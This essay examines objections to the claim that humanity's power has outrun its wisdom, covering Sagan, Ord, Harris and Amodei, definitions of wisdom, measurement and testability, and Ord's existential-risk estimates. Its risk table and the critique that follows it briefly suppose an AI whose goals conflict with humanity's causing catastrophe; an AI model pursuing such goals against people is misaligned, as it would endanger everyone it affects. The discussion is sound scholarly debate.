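# Objections to the claim that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom

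## The argument that power has outrun wisdom

Many writers on technology hold that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that the mismatch is dangerous. The claimed shortfall is often called the "wisdom gap". The idea took its modern shape after 1945, when nuclear weapons gave a few governments the means to destroy whole countries. Writers have since applied it to social media, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). Its many critics call it vague, untestable, elitist, self-serving or paternalistic, or think that better technology will deal with the dangers anyway. They often attack different parts of the argument, and sometimes different arguments altogether.

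The argument's best-known sentence comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he granted that many of today's dangers come from science and technology, but wrote that they arise more fundamentally "because we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Sagan had studied one of those dangers, nuclear winter, which he and his colleagues described in 1983. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out, and chills the Earth for years. In *Pale Blue Dot* he imagined species on many planets discovering science and acquiring the means to wreck their worlds. Some then set limits on themselves and get through the "time of perils", while others die out.

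The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) quotes Sagan's line in *The Precipice* and makes it central to his book about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. He writes that humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all, and lags dangerously behind". He compares our species, about 200,000 years into a typical mammalian run of a million, to a sixteen-year-old who is just strong enough to get into serious trouble. Ord does not oppose technology, because he thinks a natural disaster would eventually destroy humanity without it, and he expects humanity to survive.

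Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist, makes the argument mostly about software. The Center for Humane Technology, which he co-founded, defines the "Wisdom Gap" as the gap between the rising complexity of the world's problems and people's ability to make sense of them. In an interview with Frueh (2023), *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*, Harris said that the complexity of technology's consequences is growing exponentially, but the wisdom and awareness of institutions and culture are not, and that risk and fragility grow in the gap between the two.

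*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also draws on Sagan. The essay came out on 26 January 2026, and Kahn (2026) covered it the following day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei writes that AI is about to give humanity almost unimaginable power, and he finds it "deeply unclear" whether our society, politics and technology are mature enough to handle it. His doubt that we have the maturity is a weaker claim than Sagan and Ord's assertion that we lack the wisdom.

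### The argument in five steps

None of the four sets the reasoning out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Humanity's destructive power has grown fast.
2. Its wisdom has grown more slowly.
3. The difference between the two raises the chance of disaster.
4. More wisdom would lower that chance.
5. So society should slow the growth of power, speed up the growth of wisdom, or do both.

Power in the sense of step 1 grows when weapons become more destructive. Ord notes that the single bomb dropped on Hiroshima did as much damage as thousands of ordinary bombs, and six years later one thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. Power also grows when more people can use what already exists, which is what worries Amodei most about biology. Few people have had both the skill and the wish to release a plague. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people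 with sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it failed to produce anthrax and Ebola because it lacked the expertise and resources. An AI system that could coach an ordinary person through such work over weeks or months would remove much of the protection that this lack of skill has provided, without any pathogen becoming deadlier.

Step 2 is a claim about relative speed, so one can accept it without believing that people are getting worse. Ord counts the spread of rights to women, children and minorities, and the declining acceptance of violence, as real moral progress, but he thinks humanity still lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes it could not recover from. The Center for Humane Technology goes further, arguing that technology reduces wisdom as well as increasing power. It says that products that exploit people's cognitive limits and their need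 for social validation leave them less able to understand the problems that technology has complicated. If that is right, the gap between power and wisdom would widen even if nobody invented anything more dangerous.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is Ord's main illustration of how people behave with such power. The captain of a Soviet submarine, B-59, out of radio contact and under depth charges from an American warship, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines in the group, those two men could have launched, but B-59 also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Meanwhile, American leaders were planning an invasion of Cuba without knowing that the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons on the island for use against an invasion fleet. Ord puts the chance that the crisis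 would have escalated to nuclear war at between 10% and 50%. The episode is good evidence that leaders can hold enormous power while knowing very little about their situation. It is weaker evidence for a trend, since we can't judge from one week in 1962 whether governments have become wiser since.

Step 3 requires getting from a gap to a probability. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, Ord (2020) starts with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Humanity has survived these for about 2,000 centuries. If they had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower. Humanity has no such record of surviving human-made risk. Ord guesses that it was about 1% over the twentieth century, and he puts existential risk in the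 twenty-first at about one in six.

Humanity would be unlikely to survive many centuries at that level of risk. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving another four centuries would be (5/6)<sup>4</sup>, or about 48%, and its chance of surviving ten would be about 16%. Ord expects the rate to rise each century for as long as power outgrows wisdom, which would lower those chances. He calls his figures best guesses, but gives them because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%.

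Step 4 is a separate claim from step 3, because a gap could be dangerous even if wisdom would not reduce the danger. Ord thinks wisdom would help because the greatest risks come from human action, which humans can change. In practice he has institutions in mind. He told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, that a more mature humanity would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as it now puts into developing them. The goal is what Ord calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* explains that the risk need not reach zero, but it has to keep falling or settle at an extremely low level, because even a small constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time.

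The proponents disagree about step 5. Harris told Frueh that the two lines could meet if developers slowed down, as the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" had asked, or if governments learned to reach agreement much faster. He cited Taiwan as an example of faster agreement, because its digital minister, Audrey Tang, had built a system for drawing on citizens' collective intelligence. Ord suggested to Fitch that legislatures might reserve seats for ombudspersons who represent future generations. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian states would keep going. He saw room only for a slight moderation, in which democracies would deny autocracies the chips they need and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. He returned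 to the question of pace in September. Someone can therefore accept steps 1 to 4 and still oppose a general slowdown.

### Two versions of the argument

People use the same five steps to defend two claims of very different scope. The broad version is that society lacks the wisdom to use its technology well. The existential-risk version is that humanity's ability to cause irreversible catastrophe has outgrown its ability to prevent it.

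The second version depends on what counts as existential. Ord defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could never recover, and a permanent dystopia, such as a global tyranny that uses surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with widening the idea from extinction to these other outcomes in 2002. A new dark age would not count, however terrible, if humanity eventually recovered.

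The argument focuses on existential catastrophe for two reasons. The first comes from a thought experiment that Derek Parfit published in 1984 and Ord retells, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of all people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because killing the last survivors would also prevent every generation that might have followed. The second reason is that societies have usually learned to manage new technology by trial and error, and nobody could write better rules after an existential catastrophe.

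Attention-driven social media is a good example for the broad version. Platforms rank posts by how well they hold attention, and Harris told Frueh that this rewards short, simple fragments over context and nuance. As a result, he thinks, the public no longer shares a picture of reality and distrusts the institutions that might regulate the platforms. If he is right about all of this, the harm would be serious, but people could still notice it, argue about it, change the law, and change it again if the first attempt failed.

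An engineered pandemic, at least an extreme one, belongs to the existential-risk version of the argument. Ord argues that biotechnology will bring large gains in medicine and agriculture, along with the risk of accidents in legitimate research and of deliberately designed weapons. Amodei adds that attackers have a built-in advantage because a pathogen spreads on its own, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across huge numbers of people. As an example of prevention lagging behind, he notes that the United States has no federal rule requiring companies that synthesise genes to screen orders for pathogens, and that in an MIT study 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

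Most biological attacks would not be existential catastrophes. Amodei writes of casualties in the millions or more, which would be a historic disaster but still leave humanity with a future. His more extreme case is "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the ordinary ones. Existing organisms might be unable to digest mirror life, and in the worst case it could crowd out all other life. Scientists remain very unsure whether anyone could make such organisms and what they would do.

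A person can hold one version without the other, and Fitch's interview with Ord suggests that he comes close to doing so. He says the benefits of technology overall have far exceeded its everyday risks, and he points to the steady rise in life expectancy and incomes over the past few centuries. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that society generally mishandles its inventions. He thinks humanity has not learned to deal with the small chance of a very severe outcome, because it has not had enough generations of technological progress to find out how bad the rare events can be. Harris, by contrast, moves between the versions within a single answer. He first tells Frueh that "externalities and risk and fragility" grow in the gap, then that existential risk does. Evidence about news feeds could support the first statement but have little bearing on the second.

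### Where each objection strikes

The main objections do not all meet the argument at the same point.

- Critics who find it vague attack the comparison of step 1 with step 2. Unless someone can say what wisdom is, they argue, nobody can say that it has grown more slowly than power.
- The charge of untestability covers steps 2 to 4: even with a definition, critics doubt that any observation could count against the claims about slow growth, added danger and cure.
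- Those who complain of elitism are asking who gets to judge step 2, since somebody has to pronounce everyone else immature.
- Suspicion of self-interest falls on the speaker, who may stand to gain if others accept the argument, and leaves the steps themselves alone.
- Opponents of paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good and against their will, object to step 5, and above all to slowing things down.
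- The techno-optimist reply is that further technology and growth remove the dangers that technology creates. People who give it reject steps 4 and 5, because they think that neither greater wisdom nor restraint does the work.

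## What "wisdom" is supposed to mean

Some of the people who worry most about the wisdom gap admit that they can't define wisdom. In *A loop theory of wisdom* (2020), Geoff Mulgan asked how a society could actually become wiser, so that wisdom would be more than "a vague invocation". He and Rufus Pollock conceded in *Bridging the Wisdom Gap* (Life Itself, 2020) that wisdom is "not well-defined", and they deliberately gave no simple definition.

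The vagueness objection is that an argument can't rest on a quantity nobody has defined. To claim that wisdom has grown more slowly than power, someone has to know roughly how much each has changed over the same period. Instead, proponents usually pick a failure, such as climate change, call it unwise, and explain it by a shortage of wisdom. If "wisdom" means whatever would have prevented the failure, the explanation is empty, like saying that a drug makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Otherwise, proponents need to explain what wisdom is and how a whole civilisation can have it.

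### What the proponents mean

Ord's fullest answer is a list of "civilizational virtues". Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, quotes the passage of *The Precipice* in which Ord treats everyone who has lived or will live as a single group and asks which of humanity's dispositions help it flourish. Ord thinks humanity is imprudent when it gambles with its whole future, impatient when it favours one generation over all later ones, and poorly self-disciplined when it neglects risks it knows about. His list also includes hope, perseverance and responsibility, and he suggests that humanity's treatment of animals and the environment may show a lack of compassion and stewardship. Sandberg adds motives that might lead individuals to protect the future, such as gratitude to past generations and a sense of unity with the rest of humanity.

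The Center for Humane Technology uses a less demanding definition, under which a society is wise enough if it can make sense of its problems. The definition doesn't require patience or compassion. The gap can close if people get better at understanding their problems or if the problems become simpler. The Center hopes that better-designed technology will both reduce complexity and improve people's capacity to respond.

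Mulgan and Pollock also compare wisdom with complexity, but by wisdom they mean the capacity to manage complexity well, which includes both making good choices and acting on them. They distinguish wisdom from intelligence with two examples. A crowd becomes more intelligent when it gets better at guessing the weight of a pig, while a group with strongly opposed opinions becomes wiser when it finds a way to discuss them constructively and change its positions. They offer hints about what makes a choice good, such as thinking long-term and considering harm to outsiders, but otherwise leave that question to future research.

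In an earlier passage, which the online lexicon Second Renaissance reproduces, Pollock described the gap in more personal terms. He contrasted humanity's "techno-intellectual" maturity with its "emotional-spiritual" maturity, which he thinks has barely developed in a few hundred thousand years. Ord would hardly agree, since he counts the spread of rights as real moral progress.

The shortest definition comes from Bostrom, who suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we think of wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". He notes that a society with more collective intelligence, as he defines it, need not be wiser. He also imagines a "wise singleton". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that a singleton has internal coordination and no opponents, and that "wise" means patient and savvy about existential risks. A wise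 singleton could apparently take over much of the accessible universe with only human intelligence. If so, humanity lacks patience, attention to the largest risks, or the ability to act together, rather than intelligence, and only patience and attention to risk are "wisdom" in this sense. Ord, by contrast, lists coordination alongside maturity and foresight among the things humanity lacks.

### Where the definitions pull apart

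These differences matter because the qualities don't all rise and fall together. Climate change, which nearly everyone in this debate cites, is an example. *Virtue Ethics and Postponing Human Extinction* (Charles Bryan, 2025) reports that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose from 354 to 425 parts per million between 1990 and 2024, and over the same years scientists came to understand the climate much better. Someone who equates wisdom with understanding could say that humanity became wiser about the climate, while someone who equates it with patience or self-discipline would see little sign of that. The Center could answer that the problem also grew more complex, perhaps faster than the understanding did, but it would then need a way to measure complexity.

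The Center says that the world's biggest problems are coordination problems, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of wisdom. In a coordination problem, each party may understand the situation perfectly and still do the harmful thing, because restraint benefits it only if the others show restraint too. Better sense-making would help parties who were confused about the problem, but it would do much less for two rival governments that both know an arms race is dangerous and can't verify each other's promises.

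Ord's virtues can also conflict. Sandberg's example is the "coal question", whether to leave fossil fuels in the ground for later generations. A country that did so would show patience, but it might leave its living citizens worse off, which might not look compassionate if many of them were poor. Unity and truthfulness can conflict too. A government that silences its critics may find it easier to act quickly on a threat, but it may also take longer to learn that it has misjudged one.

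Even a single item on the list, such as prudence, can have two meanings. Philosophers have traditionally used the word for the ability to govern oneself by reason, which is close to what Aristotle called practical wisdom. Sandberg observes that Ord's use is closer to the everyday meaning, caution. The two meanings conflict whenever reason favours taking a risk, so Sandberg pairs caution with courage, the disposition to manage risk in a well-adjusted way.

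The objection seriously weakens the broad argument as people usually state it, because a speaker who can switch between defining wisdom as understanding, patience or compassion will always find one that has lagged behind power. An optimist could use the same freedom to find one that has kept up.

### Older teachings about wisdom

Religious and philosophical traditions have thought about wisdom for much longer than futurists have. David Atkinson, an honorary assistant bishop who reviewed Ord's book for the *Church Times* in October 2020, admired its analysis of the risks and agreed that humanity must develop wisdom alongside its technologies. But he complained that Ord did not mention any of humanity's traditions of wisdom teaching, or the transcendent values that motivate many people. He thought Ord's optimism about progress took little account of the sin, selfishness and stupidity that lead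 to human failures. He recommended reading the book with *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, which covers many of the same themes from a different starting point.

Those traditions might supply the missing content. Bryan writes that Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, ranked wisdom first among the four cardinal virtues, ahead of justice, temperance and courage, and love first among the three theological virtues, ahead of faith and hope. Bryan argues that love should guide wisdom. As one virtue among seven, wisdom here is narrower than in Ord's usage, where it covers more or less everything humanity would need to handle its power. Bryan also cites the psychologists Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman, who concluded that most cultures in history have endorsed six similar clusters of character strengths, one of which is wisdom and knowledge.

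If Peterson and Seligman are right, different traditions share a core meaning of "wisdom", and the critic who calls the word meaningless has gone too far. But traditions that agree on the names of the virtues can still disagree about particular cases, such as whether editing human embryos would show a lack of wisdom. Some virtues also don't apply to a civilisation. Sandberg thinks temperance doesn't, because a civilisation probably has no sense of pleasure or pain to be temperate about.

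### From wise people to a wise civilisation

Psychologists have studied what makes one person wiser than another, which is a more tractable question. Bryan dates the growth of this research from the 1980s, when the German psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues treated wisdom as expertise in the conduct of life, meaning knowledge that allows good judgement in complex and uncertain practical matters. In their approach, known as the Berlin wisdom paradigm, researchers ask people to think aloud about a difficult life problem, such as that of a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters then score each answer for factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to deal with its problems, attention to people's circumstances and stage of life, tolerance of different values, and recognition of uncertainty. People who flatly say that no girl of fifteen should marry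 get a low score, while those who ask whether she is seriously ill, or lives in a society where early marriage is normal, get a higher one.

Later psychologists proposed other definitions, and in 2020 Igor Grossmann and colleagues tried to reconcile them in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*. Their common model combines moral aspirations with habits of thought. The aspirations include balancing one's own interests against other people's and caring about the truth. The habits include humility about what one knows, looking at a problem from several points of view, and adapting to the context.

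Researchers can therefore give "wisdom" a usable meaning for individuals, but scoring humanity as a whole is harder. They can't ask a civilisation to think aloud, as they can a person. They could average the scores of a large sample of people, but nobody ran such tests in 1900, so the average couldn't show a long-term trend. It would also leave out the institutions through which people act together.

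Summativism is the view that a group has a virtue when most of its members have it. Sandberg thinks this is too weak, because groups have abilities that no member has. A crew can navigate a naval vessel that no single sailor could. Individual scientists are biased and make mistakes, but science as a whole gradually corrects the mistakes. Groups can also be less wise than their members, as when careful leaders on both sides of a rivalry build weapons that make everyone less safe. The case of submarine B-59 shows that we might learn little from an average. There was no launch because the flotilla's commander happened to be aboard and had to agree to one. A wisdom score for the Soviet navy would not have reflected that rule or who was sailing on which boat.

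A deeper doubt is whether humanity can be wise or foolish at all. Ord concedes, in an article for the World Economic Forum (2020), that thinking from humanity's perspective can feel unnatural "because humanity is not a coherent agent". One might go further and argue that large-scale history follows economic or ecological laws whatever anyone intends, so that calling humanity foolish would be like calling the weather foolish. Sandberg answers with cases in which a few people changed the whole system, such as the Bretton Woods meeting of 1944, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He does not claim that humanity already acts as one agent. He says its institutions can reflect on what it does but have too little control over what states do. Treaties such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, show that institutions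 can sometimes control what states do.

Most of the argument can survive without settling this question. Ord presents the civilisational virtues as either morally fundamental or simply a way to diagnose humanity's weaknesses, and the second reading doesn't require a collective mind. Sandberg contrasts two accounts of group virtue. Miranda Fricker's requires the members to commit themselves to a good end because it is good. Donald Beggs's requires only that the group reliably behave well, so even a market of self-interested traders could count as virtuous if it brought general prosperity. Behaviour is what matters for survival. Wisdom can also be studied in bodies smaller than humanity. Mulgan's *Loops for Wisdom* offers a framework that schools, companies and governments could use for design and training. A government department can at least keep records of its decisions and learn from them.

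### Cultural lag

Sociologists argued over a similar idea a century ago. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that material culture, such as machines and buildings, usually changes first, and that laws, customs and institutions adjust to it later. He called the delay "cultural lag". Industrial accidents were one of his main examples. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories in the later nineteenth century, but an injured worker still had to sue the employer under common-law rules that suited small workshops. Most states adopted workers' compensation only in the 1910s, and until then many injured workers and their families got little or nothing.

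Other sociologists objected that a lag exists only by a standard that the observer supplies. Dates can show that the machines came before the new laws, but not that the laws should have come sooner. Ogburn could call the law backward only by also judging that injured workers deserved compensation. Most readers will share that judgement, but a factory owner who liked the old rules would have denied that anything was late.

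Statements about the wisdom gap depend even more on such standards, and the standards differ. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap*, a page of earlier versions of the idea, includes many quotations. One is from Martin Luther King's 1964 Nobel lecture, in which he speaks of a "moral and spiritual 'lag'" and says that people have learned to fly like birds but not to live together as brothers. Barack Obama, at Hiroshima in 2016, spoke of human institutions and a moral revolution. The anthropologist Ralph Linton named social, economic and political patterns. The mathematician John von Neumann, writing in 1955, denied that the crisis came from human error. He thought that technology had become too large for the size of the Earth and its division into states. If he was right, a wiser population in the same political system would still be in trouble.

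Ogburn's example was clearer than most of these. He named the two things that no longer matched, factory machinery and liability law, and could point to the people the mismatch hurt, so critics knew what his standard was even if they disputed it.

### Has the gap grown?

Even if everyone agreed on a definition and someone produced scores for power and wisdom, the claim that the gap is growing would still need a rule for comparing them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that power rises from 10 to 40 and wisdom from 2 to 10. The gap widens from 8 to 30 if it is measured as the difference between the scores, but narrows from 5 to 4 if it is measured as the ratio of power to wisdom.

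Choosing the difference doesn't settle the matter either, since the result depends on the size of the units. Choosing the ratio avoids that problem, but then the result depends on where each scale puts its zero. The same history can come out in several ways:

| How wisdom is scored | Power | Wisdom | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10 → 40 | 2 → 10 | 8 → 30 | 5 → 4 |
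| Every score multiplied by 5 | 10 → 40 | 10 → 50 | 0 → −10 | 1 → 0.8 |
| 10 added to every score | 10 → 40 | 12 → 20 | −2 → 20 | 0.83 → 2 |

Multiplying the wisdom scores by five, like switching from metres to a smaller unit, turns a widening shortfall of wisdom into a surplus. Adding ten, like switching from Celsius to a scale with a lower zero, makes the ratio rise instead of fall. The society is the same in every row. A scale such as the Berlin raters use has no natural zero or unit, and no one knows how many points on it would match a megaton of explosive. Sagan wrote that we had not become "commensurately" wise, but "commensurate" literally means measurable by the same standard, and the argument has no such standard for power and wisdom.

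Mulgan and Pollock illustrate their essay with a chart in which wisdom rises more slowly than complexity. They allow that wisdom might be falling, and say that the gap is growing either way. If power has risen and wisdom has fallen, the gap between them has grown on any scale that ranks more above less, but if both have risen, whether it has grown depends on the scales used to measure them. The Center for Humane Technology's claim that technology makes people worse at understanding their problems is therefore clearer than the claim that wisdom has grown slowly. It is also harder to establish, because it requires evidence of a decline.

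### Replacing the word

A claim that uses a vague word can still be true. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but a man with none is bald. Mulgan and Pollock compare humanity to five-year-olds with machine guns, and we don't need to define maturity to know that the guns should be taken away. This defence of vague words works when the claim is true under every reasonable meaning of the word. It nearly works for the claim that humanity lacked wisdom in the Cuban Missile Crisis, when understanding, patience and coordination all fell short. It doesn't work for the claim that wisdom has fallen further behind since then, because that depends on which meaning is used.

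The existential-risk version of the claim has a better option, which is to drop the word "wisdom". The title of Ord's 2020 talk, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, already treats wisdom as whatever would keep us from destroying ourselves. Without the word, the claim is that humanity can now cause an irreversible catastrophe but cannot keep the probability of one below a stated level, such as one in a thousand per century. The level is open to argument, but it is explicit. Ord's estimate for this century is one in six, more than 160 times the one-in-a-thousand level.

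Probability also provides the missing common unit. Suppose *N* groups could each cause such a catastrophe, and each has a small chance *q* of doing so in a given year despite all efforts at prevention. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is close to *N* × *q* when *N* × *q* is small. With 10 groups and a *q* of 0.1%, it is about 1%. If the number of groups then rises to 40 while better prevention halves *q* to 0.05%, the yearly chance doubles to about 2%, so power has outrun prevention even though prevention improved. If *q* had fallen to 0.02% instead, the chance would have dropped to about 0.8%, and prevention would have outrun power. These figures are also invented, and estimating the real ones is a separate problem, but rescaling can't reverse the result.

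The replacement does not help the broad version, because attention spans, mental health, inequality and political discontent have no single outcome whose probability could stand in for wisdom. Anyone defending that version has to name, for each technology, the institution that has fallen behind and the harm that results, as Ogburn did.

It also weakens the case for wisdom as a remedy. If "wisdom" means whatever lowers the risk, more of it lowers the risk by definition, and step 4 of the argument no longer gives any practical guidance. A vaccine factory or a reliable lock on a missile would count as wisdom. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, it is an open question whether patience and compassion reduce the risk more than vaccines and locks do. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the virtues on Ord's list would reduce it nearly enough.

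A safe world could also be a bad one. Sandberg warns that a singleton might be good at reducing risk and still be "a profoundly unvirtuous state". He also argues that peace can exist for poor reasons, such as totalitarian rule or a nuclear stand-off. Ord's definition of existential risk covers part of this worry, since it counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. But deciding which lasting regimes are dystopias depends on the disputed values. A defender can avoid that dispute by limiting the claim to extinction and unrecoverable collapse, but the claim would then not cover a tyranny that keeps everyone alive.

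Finally, a civilisation could have a low probability of catastrophe, or even none, and still have nothing worth doing. King's complaint about "improved means to an unimproved end", a phrase he borrowed from Thoreau, would apply to it. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill leave the question of what survival is for to a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity, once safe, would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Sandberg doubts that humanity can put off becoming virtuous until then. He thinks people will need virtue to get through the dangerous period, and that the value of the reflection will depend on the institutions they build on the way.

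## Whether the claim can be tested

Sagan wrote that if humanity keeps accumulating power without wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves", in a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*. Because the warning has no deadline, it is consistent with a catastrophe tomorrow or another thousand years without one. Critics think the whole argument can fit any outcome in this way, because its proponents attribute bad outcomes to folly and good ones to luck.

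The story of submarine B-59 is open to this complaint. People cite it as proof that humans can't handle nuclear weapons, but they would have drawn the same conclusion if the crew had fired their nuclear torpedo. An optimist could call the episode a success, since Arkhipov judged the situation correctly and the launch needed his consent. One way to settle the matter is to ask whether the same safeguard would have worked again. It existed only because Arkhipov happened to be aboard, which makes it fair to call the outcome lucky. The good outcome alone would not justify that description.

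### What would count against each step

Step 2 of the argument is that wisdom has grown more slowly than power. Nobody can test that until "wisdom" has a fixed meaning, but in the existential-risk version it need only mean prevention, which is easier to check. Every two years, researchers could repeat the MIT test in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order for the 1918 influenza sequence. If the number of companies that filled it fell to 20 and then to 2, while the number of people able to misuse the product hardly changed, prevention would be catching up with power in that field, and the claim that the gap is widening would be false there.

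If step 3 is right and the gap raises the chance of disaster, people who handle dangerous things should have more accidents when their safeguards are weak. Laboratories that work on deadly pathogens vary in their precautions, so investigators could compare how many pathogens escape from each per year of work. If the careless laboratories had no more escapes than the careful ones, that would count against step 3, at least in biology. The comparison would need complete records, and careless laboratories may also fail to record their accidents.

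Testing step 4, that more wisdom would lower the danger, requires comparing places that differ in wisdom. Some governments have commissioners or citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, which would count as patience, one of the virtues on Ord's list. If those governments did no more to prevent pandemics or restrain weapons research than similar governments without such institutions, that would count against step 4. If they did more, the result would be harder to interpret, because a country that creates such an institution probably already cared about the future.

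Results like these could refute parts of the argument without refuting all of it. A defender of the broad version can respond to good news about one technology, such as gene synthesis, by pointing to another, such as social media. The existential-risk version is harder to defend this way, because people like Ord name specific dangers and estimate the risk from each. Good news about the largest risk should lower their estimate of the total.

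### What survival shows

Humanity's survival since 1945 is only very weak evidence against a high risk of extinction. If the risk had been one in six per century all along, the chance of surviving the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would have been (5/6)<sup>0.81</sup>, or about 0.86. If there had been no risk, the chance would have been 1. Survival therefore supports "no risk" over "one in six per century" by only about 1.16 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1945 should now give the one-in-six risk a probability of about 46%, down from 50%. Humanity would have to last more than 1,600 years before its survival supported "no risk" by 20 to 1.

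Ord's actual claim is even harder to test this way, because his one in six doesn't apply to the past. He says in Oxford Alumni's *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE* that it is the chance of not getting through the next hundred years, and he puts the risk over the whole twentieth century at only about 1%. If the one in six began in 2020 and is spread evenly over the hundred years, the chance of surviving both the twentieth century and the six years since 2020 was about 98%, leaving aside the years from 2000 to 2020. Survival then favours "no risk" over Ord's estimates by about 1.02 to 1, which is close to no evidence.

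The historical record also has a selection effect, since no one is left to record an extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets with an extinction risk of one in six per century and another 1,000 with no risk. After 81 years, about 863 of the dangerous planets and all of the safe ones still have historians. All of these historians will report that their species has survived so far, and their only clue to which kind of planet they live on is that slightly more historians live on safe ones. Some philosophers think survivors can't use even that clue, because they could not have observed anything else. If they are right, the ratio of 1,000 to 863 in favor of a safe planet becomes 1 to 1, and survival is no evidence either way.

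Natural risks are easier to estimate. Humanity has survived them for about 200,000 years, and the fossil record includes species that died out, so the evidence doesn't come only from survivors. Even a hostile 2020 review of *The Precipice*, published by the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, calls Ord's treatment of natural risks "rigorous and informative".

History is also more useful for estimating the risk of disasters that leave survivors. Most nuclear wars would leave somebody to write about them, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence about how likely one is. If the chance of one had been 5% every year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would have been less than 2%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 44%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5% but very weak evidence against 1%, which would still be alarming because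 it makes a nuclear war more likely than not within 70 years.

### The one-in-six estimate and its critics

Most of Ord's one in six comes from dangers that have never killed large numbers of people. His main estimates for the next hundred years are:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
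| Something unforeseen | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

The first three rows add up to one in six on their own, and AI accounts for 60% of that.

The Washington Legal Foundation's reviewer thinks Ord's one in ten estimate for AI has no basis. Astronomers can track asteroids and study past impacts, but there are no past AI catastrophes to study, so the reviewer considers the question of how likely they are "unintelligible" rather than difficult. Ord based his estimate partly on a survey in which experts gave about even odds that AI with general abilities would arrive within a century, and partly on his view that such a system would be powerful and hard to align with human values. The reviewer calls this a hunch, a survey of hunches and some speculation, and says Ord's overall figure of one in six is what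 scientists call "not even wrong".

The reviewer asks whether an expert has the facts needed to make a claim with any confidence. The reviewer doesn't require strict falsifiability, which would rule out much of psychology and economics. The forecast that the Sun will engulf the Earth in billions of years meets this standard because the physics behind it is well tested, even though nobody alive will see it happen. Ord's one in ten estimate for AI does badly by the same standard. But a lack of good evidence that the risk is one in ten isn't evidence that it is one in a million, and a government deciding what to spend on AI safety has to use some estimate of the risk.

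Ord admits much of this himself. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warnings that the numbers are not completely objective or precise, and that he means them to show "the right order of magnitude". He gives numbers anyway because vague language would protect him from criticism, and he writes that he would "love to be pinned down". A published number is easier to criticize, but it still can't be tested if the only event that could settle the matter is one that nobody survives.

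Other pessimists have reached similar or higher figures. *High risk, low reward* reports that the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100, and that the median participant at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford put the chance of human extinction by then at 19%. These figures don't independently confirm Ord's, because Rees was talking about collapse, which humanity might recover from, and people who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are likely to be more worried about it than most.

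James Fodor, one of Ord's more detailed critics, tried to show how the numbers could come out far lower. For an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, he argues, five things must happen, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

- A pathogen capable of it must be biologically possible (1%).
- It must become feasible to make within a century (10%).
- Someone must produce and release it (20%).
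- Public health measures must fail in all the major countries (10%).
- Tests, treatments and vaccines must come too late (10%).

Multiplied together, these make two in a million, more than 16,000 times lower than Ord's one in 30.

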